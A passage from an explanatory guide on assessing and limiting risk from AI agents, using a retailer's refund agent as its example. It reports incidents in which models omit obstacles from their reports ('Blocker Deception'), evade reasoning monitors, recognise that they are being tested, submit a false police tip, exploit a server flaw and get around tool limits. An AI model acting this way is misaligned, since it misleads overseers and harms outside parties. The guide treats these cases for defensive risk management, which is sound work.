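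Event triggers work only if somebody notices the event. Fraudsters may slowly learn which claims the agent accepts, or customers' habits may shift, without any change to the agent. The retailer should therefore keep a quarterly review to catch what the triggers miss.

Liu and colleagues advise reassessing an agent after any change in its capabilities, tools or deployment context. Repeating the whole assessment every time would soon lead staff to stop reporting small changes, so it is more practical to match the scope of the reassessment to the size of the change.

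| Trigger | What may have changed | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rate, kinds of error, resistance to planted instructions | All tests of the agent and of the checks on it |
| New tool or permission | The worst the agent can do | Risk identification and the inherent score |
| New data source | Routes for false data and planted text | Taint tracing, and attack tests on the new route |
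| New prompt | Decisions, and which cases count as exceptions | A sample of decisions, including refusals |
| Volume up by a quarter | Monthly frequencies and reviewers' workload | The loss calculation and the daily ceiling |
| Incident or red alert | The assumptions behind the score | The affected entry, and any entry that relies on the same control |
| Change or failure in a connected agent | The data and instructions the agent receives | Tests of the whole workflow |

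A rise in volume is the easiest trigger to overlook, because it can happen without any change to the agent. If the refund agent's cases double, 40 wrong refunds a month get past the second model instead of 20, and together they cost $3,200. Normal payments also rise to about $53,000 a day, so the retailer has to raise the $40,000 ceiling. If it raises the ceiling to $80,000, the expected cost of fraud doubles to $4,000. The total is then $7,200, which is over the $5,000 limit even though the agent is as accurate as before.

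Small changes can also add up. Ten edits to the prompt may each look too minor to matter, so the team should compare the current prompt with the last one it approved, not with last week's.

Narayanan and Nagaraj automate two of these triggers. Their system stores a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt's text, and suspends the agent if the running prompt gives a different code. It also checks with the supplier which model version is in use, hourly in the highest risk tier, daily in the middle tier and weekly in the lowest. With daily checks, a faulty update to the refund agent's model could cost about $5,300 before the system detected it, compared with $37,000 with weekly checks.

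When the version changes, their system suspends the agent, discards its reasoning baseline and repeats its tests, with no waivers in the top two tiers. This is safe, but it takes the retailer's agent out of service whenever the supplier releases a new version. If the supplier agrees, it would be better to stay on a fixed version and run the new one on copies of live cases until it passes. The version check finds only the changes that a supplier reports. To catch others, the retailer could run the same 200 past cases every night and check whether the decisions change more than usual.

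### Why a better model still needs a new score

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), the model scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A retailer whose agent ran on the older model would have good reason to switch.

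The safety results were more mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra and its cheaper companion, Sol, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report for the release, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, but a retailer that built its own agent would have to write and test its own instructions.

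For the refund agent, an obstacle might be a tracking service that doesn't respond. Suppose the old model notes that it has no tracking data, and the second model uses that note to spot doubtful payments. The new model makes fewer mistakes but often leaves out the note. On these invented figures, the upgrade raises the residual risk:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds before the check, per month | 100 | 60 |
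| Share that the second model catches | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong refunds that get through | 20 | 30 |
| Monthly loss | $1,600 | $2,400 |

The second model would have to catch two-thirds of the new agent's errors to keep the loss unchanged. A team that retested only the agent would record a 40% improvement.

One version of a model can also fix a fault and the next introduce a different one. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its limits. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. That improvement did not predict that GPT-6.2 Astra would leave obstacles out of its reports, so each entry in the risk register needs its own new score. It is also worth following OpenAI's example by turning every real failure of the refund agent into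 a permanent test case.

A press summary cannot replace this work. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a report that the model is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that the headline doesn't name the comparison model. A doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would matter far less than one from 20% to 40%.

Tests may be less reliable after an upgrade. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists two other findings from the system card: GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so treats similar scores as a sign of regression. The scores alone don't support that conclusion, but a retailer adopting such a model should rely less on the reasoning monitor and more on audits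 of live decisions.

The team also has to test the version it will run. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, a retailer that had scored its agent on a preview would have scored a different system from the one released.

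### A false police tip and an 81-day delay

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). They then found that it had been marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

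The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. The company suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations.

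Complaints couldn't have revealed the false tip quickly, because the spam filter kept it from the people who would have complained. Random audits would probably have missed it too, since a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including any one case. The most useful indicator would have been the number of forms submitted to outside websites. There is no good reason for a model to send information to the police during example tasks on random pages, so the first such submission could have triggered a red alert the same day.

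Limiting the browser tool would have been better still. If it could read any page but submit forms only to approved test sites, it would have blocked the tip whatever the model decided. The tool would have to check each link's final destination, because a shortened link can hide it.

In another Anthropic case, an investigation missed an incident because it searched in the wrong place. The company's July disclosures followed a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, but in August it found that it had overlooked a set of tests with internet access, which included an incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A simple filter checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, roughly 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further incidents of similar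 or worse severity.

The retailer can use the same two stages at a much smaller scale. The refund agent takes about 100,000 actions a month, so a fixed rule can check all of them every day and send only the unusual ones to a person for review. After an incident, the retailer should run the rule on every agent's logs, including those of agents that supposedly lack the permission involved.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also removed a permission after an incident. In nine of its 43 test runs of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was standard in its security tests at the time but no longer is. Removing access takes effect immediately,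 while retraining takes time and produces a new version that needs its own tests. However, tests without internet access are less like real use, so an organisation that makes this change should expect them to miss some failures.

### When one agent fails and others depend on it

Suppose the retailer scores its refund agent 20 and a stock agent 16 under the Degree of Autonomy formula. The sum of 36 has no useful meaning because it doesn't reflect whether a failure in one agent can affect the other. If the stock agent reads the refund agent's notes, one false note can harm both, yet the sum would still be 36 if the agents shared nothing and a failure in one left the other untouched.

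Narayanan and Nagaraj record these connections in a dependency graph, where an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. When an agent fails, all agents downstream of it must stop, however many steps away they are and even if they have passed their own tests. No other agents are blocked. The rule doesn't use an agent's own inherent score, because blocking on that score would shut down the riskiest agents even when everything worked.

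They try the rule on 17 invented agents at a bank, joined by 15 arrows. When the agent that executes trades fails, the rule blocks six others and leaves ten validated. The blocked agents monitor position limits, calculate exposure to trading partners, send alerts about breached limits, retrieve internal data, look up reference data and format reports.

The count of six depends on how the authors drew the map. On the same map, a failure of the credit agent or the portfolio-risk agent would block four others, and a failure of the capital reporter would block three. The simulation shows that the rule works as designed, but it does not show how far failures spread in real organisations.

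Narayanan and Nagaraj also calculate how deeply each agent is caught up in a failure:

Composite score = own inherent score + 15 × failed agents upstream + 5 × blocked agents upstream

The agent that sends alerts about breached limits has an inherent score of 16.4, which one failed agent upstream and one blocked agent raise to 36.4. The score helps staff decide what to look at first, but it doesn't determine which agents stop. If it did, three blocked agents upstream would count the same as one failed agent because of the weights.

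Two of the six blocked agents monitor the bank's trading limits. The rule switches them off when the trading agent fails, which is when the bank most needs them. Letting them run on corrupted data would also be dangerous, so a monitoring agent needs a second source of data or a person ready to take over. The retailer should check its map for the same problem before it adopts automatic blocking.

The rule assumes that the arrows never form a loop, so when agents pass work back and forth, the retailer can treat each round as a separate copy of the agent and cap the number of rounds. The map must also be complete. An agent may have started to call another that nobody listed, so the retailer can compare the map with the logs each week.

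Under Liu and colleagues' simpler rule for groups, a multi-agent system takes the tier of its highest-risk member. They argue that when agents can direct others, a high-risk agent's effects can spread to agents that would otherwise be low risk. This rule helps determine how much scrutiny a system needs before launch, while the blocking rule determines what to stop during a failure.

The highest-member rule becomes very broad when many agents are connected. In the bank simulation, 16 of the 17 agents are linked, directly or through others. If the bank treated them as one system, all 16 would be rated high risk, including one that only feeds a status dashboard and has an inherent score of 1.6. The rule can also be too lenient, because a group of medium-risk agents is still rated medium, whatever they can do together.

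### Teams that fail when every member passes

Both rules start from the individual agents, so they miss failures that arise only when agents interact. In IMDA's example, a support agent promises a refund that a revenue-protection agent blocks. Each agent could pass its own tests, so the blocking rule would stop neither.

Narayanan and Nagaraj trace such failures to tests of each agent that leave out how the others behave. A test of the support agent might check whether its promises follow the refund policy but not whether the second agent will let the payment through.

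Agents with different owners can also interfere with each other when they share a limit. If two departments' refund agents shared a daily payment limit, each would serve its own customers best by paying early, and people who complained in the evening might have to wait.

The retailer therefore has to test connected agents together as well as one by one. The risk team can plant the same wrong refunds twice, once for the second model alone and once for all the connected agents. If the second model catches 80% of the wrong refunds alone but the connected agents together stop only 60%, the residual score should use 60%.

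### Adding up risk across the organisation

The chief risk officer can keep a running total of expected losses because they add up, but can't work out the chance of a very bad month from that total. Suppose, for illustration, that the retailer has twelve agents, each with a 5% chance per month of losing $40,000, which is within the $50,000 limit on a single event.

| | Agents fail independently | One cause makes all twelve fail |
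|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per month | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Chance of any loss in a month | 46% | 5% |
| Chance of losing $120,000 or more | 2% | 5% |
| Chance of losing $480,000 | Practically zero | 5% |

Most organisations will be somewhere between the two. If each agent has a 4% monthly chance of failing alone and there is a 1% monthly chance of a shared failure, the expected loss is still $24,000 a month, but the chance of a $480,000 month during the year is about 11%. No single owner would see this risk, because every entry in the register looks acceptable.

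The most likely shared cause is a common model. If all twelve agents run on it, one faulty update can affect them all on the same day. A dependency graph that includes only agents does not show this risk. In the bank simulation, the four most important agents have no arrows between them, but the map would not show whether they used the same model. The retailer can fix this by adding each supplier's model to the map as a separate point, with an arrow to every agent that runs on it. It should add shared tools, data feeds and login systems in the same way.

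The retailer also needs a limit on the loss from any one shared cause. If it can afford to lose $200,000, no more than five agents with a $40,000 ceiling should depend on one model. Lowering every ceiling to about $16,700 would also meet the limit, but the refund agent normally pays out $27,000 a day, so it would stop every afternoon. Dividing the agents between two suppliers would halve the largest loss to $240,000, still over the limit. It would also double the testing, and the two models might share some weaknesses.

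Updating agents in stages costs less. The retailer can move one low-impact agent to a new version, wait a week, then move the others in small groups. This doesn't help when a supplier changes the model for everyone at once or when the service fails altogether.

In that case, all twelve agents may have to pause together. The refund agent's plan relies on seven clerks to take over its cases, and the other eleven plans may rely on the same seven. The chief risk officer should add up the staff needed across all the plans and decide in advance which work comes first.
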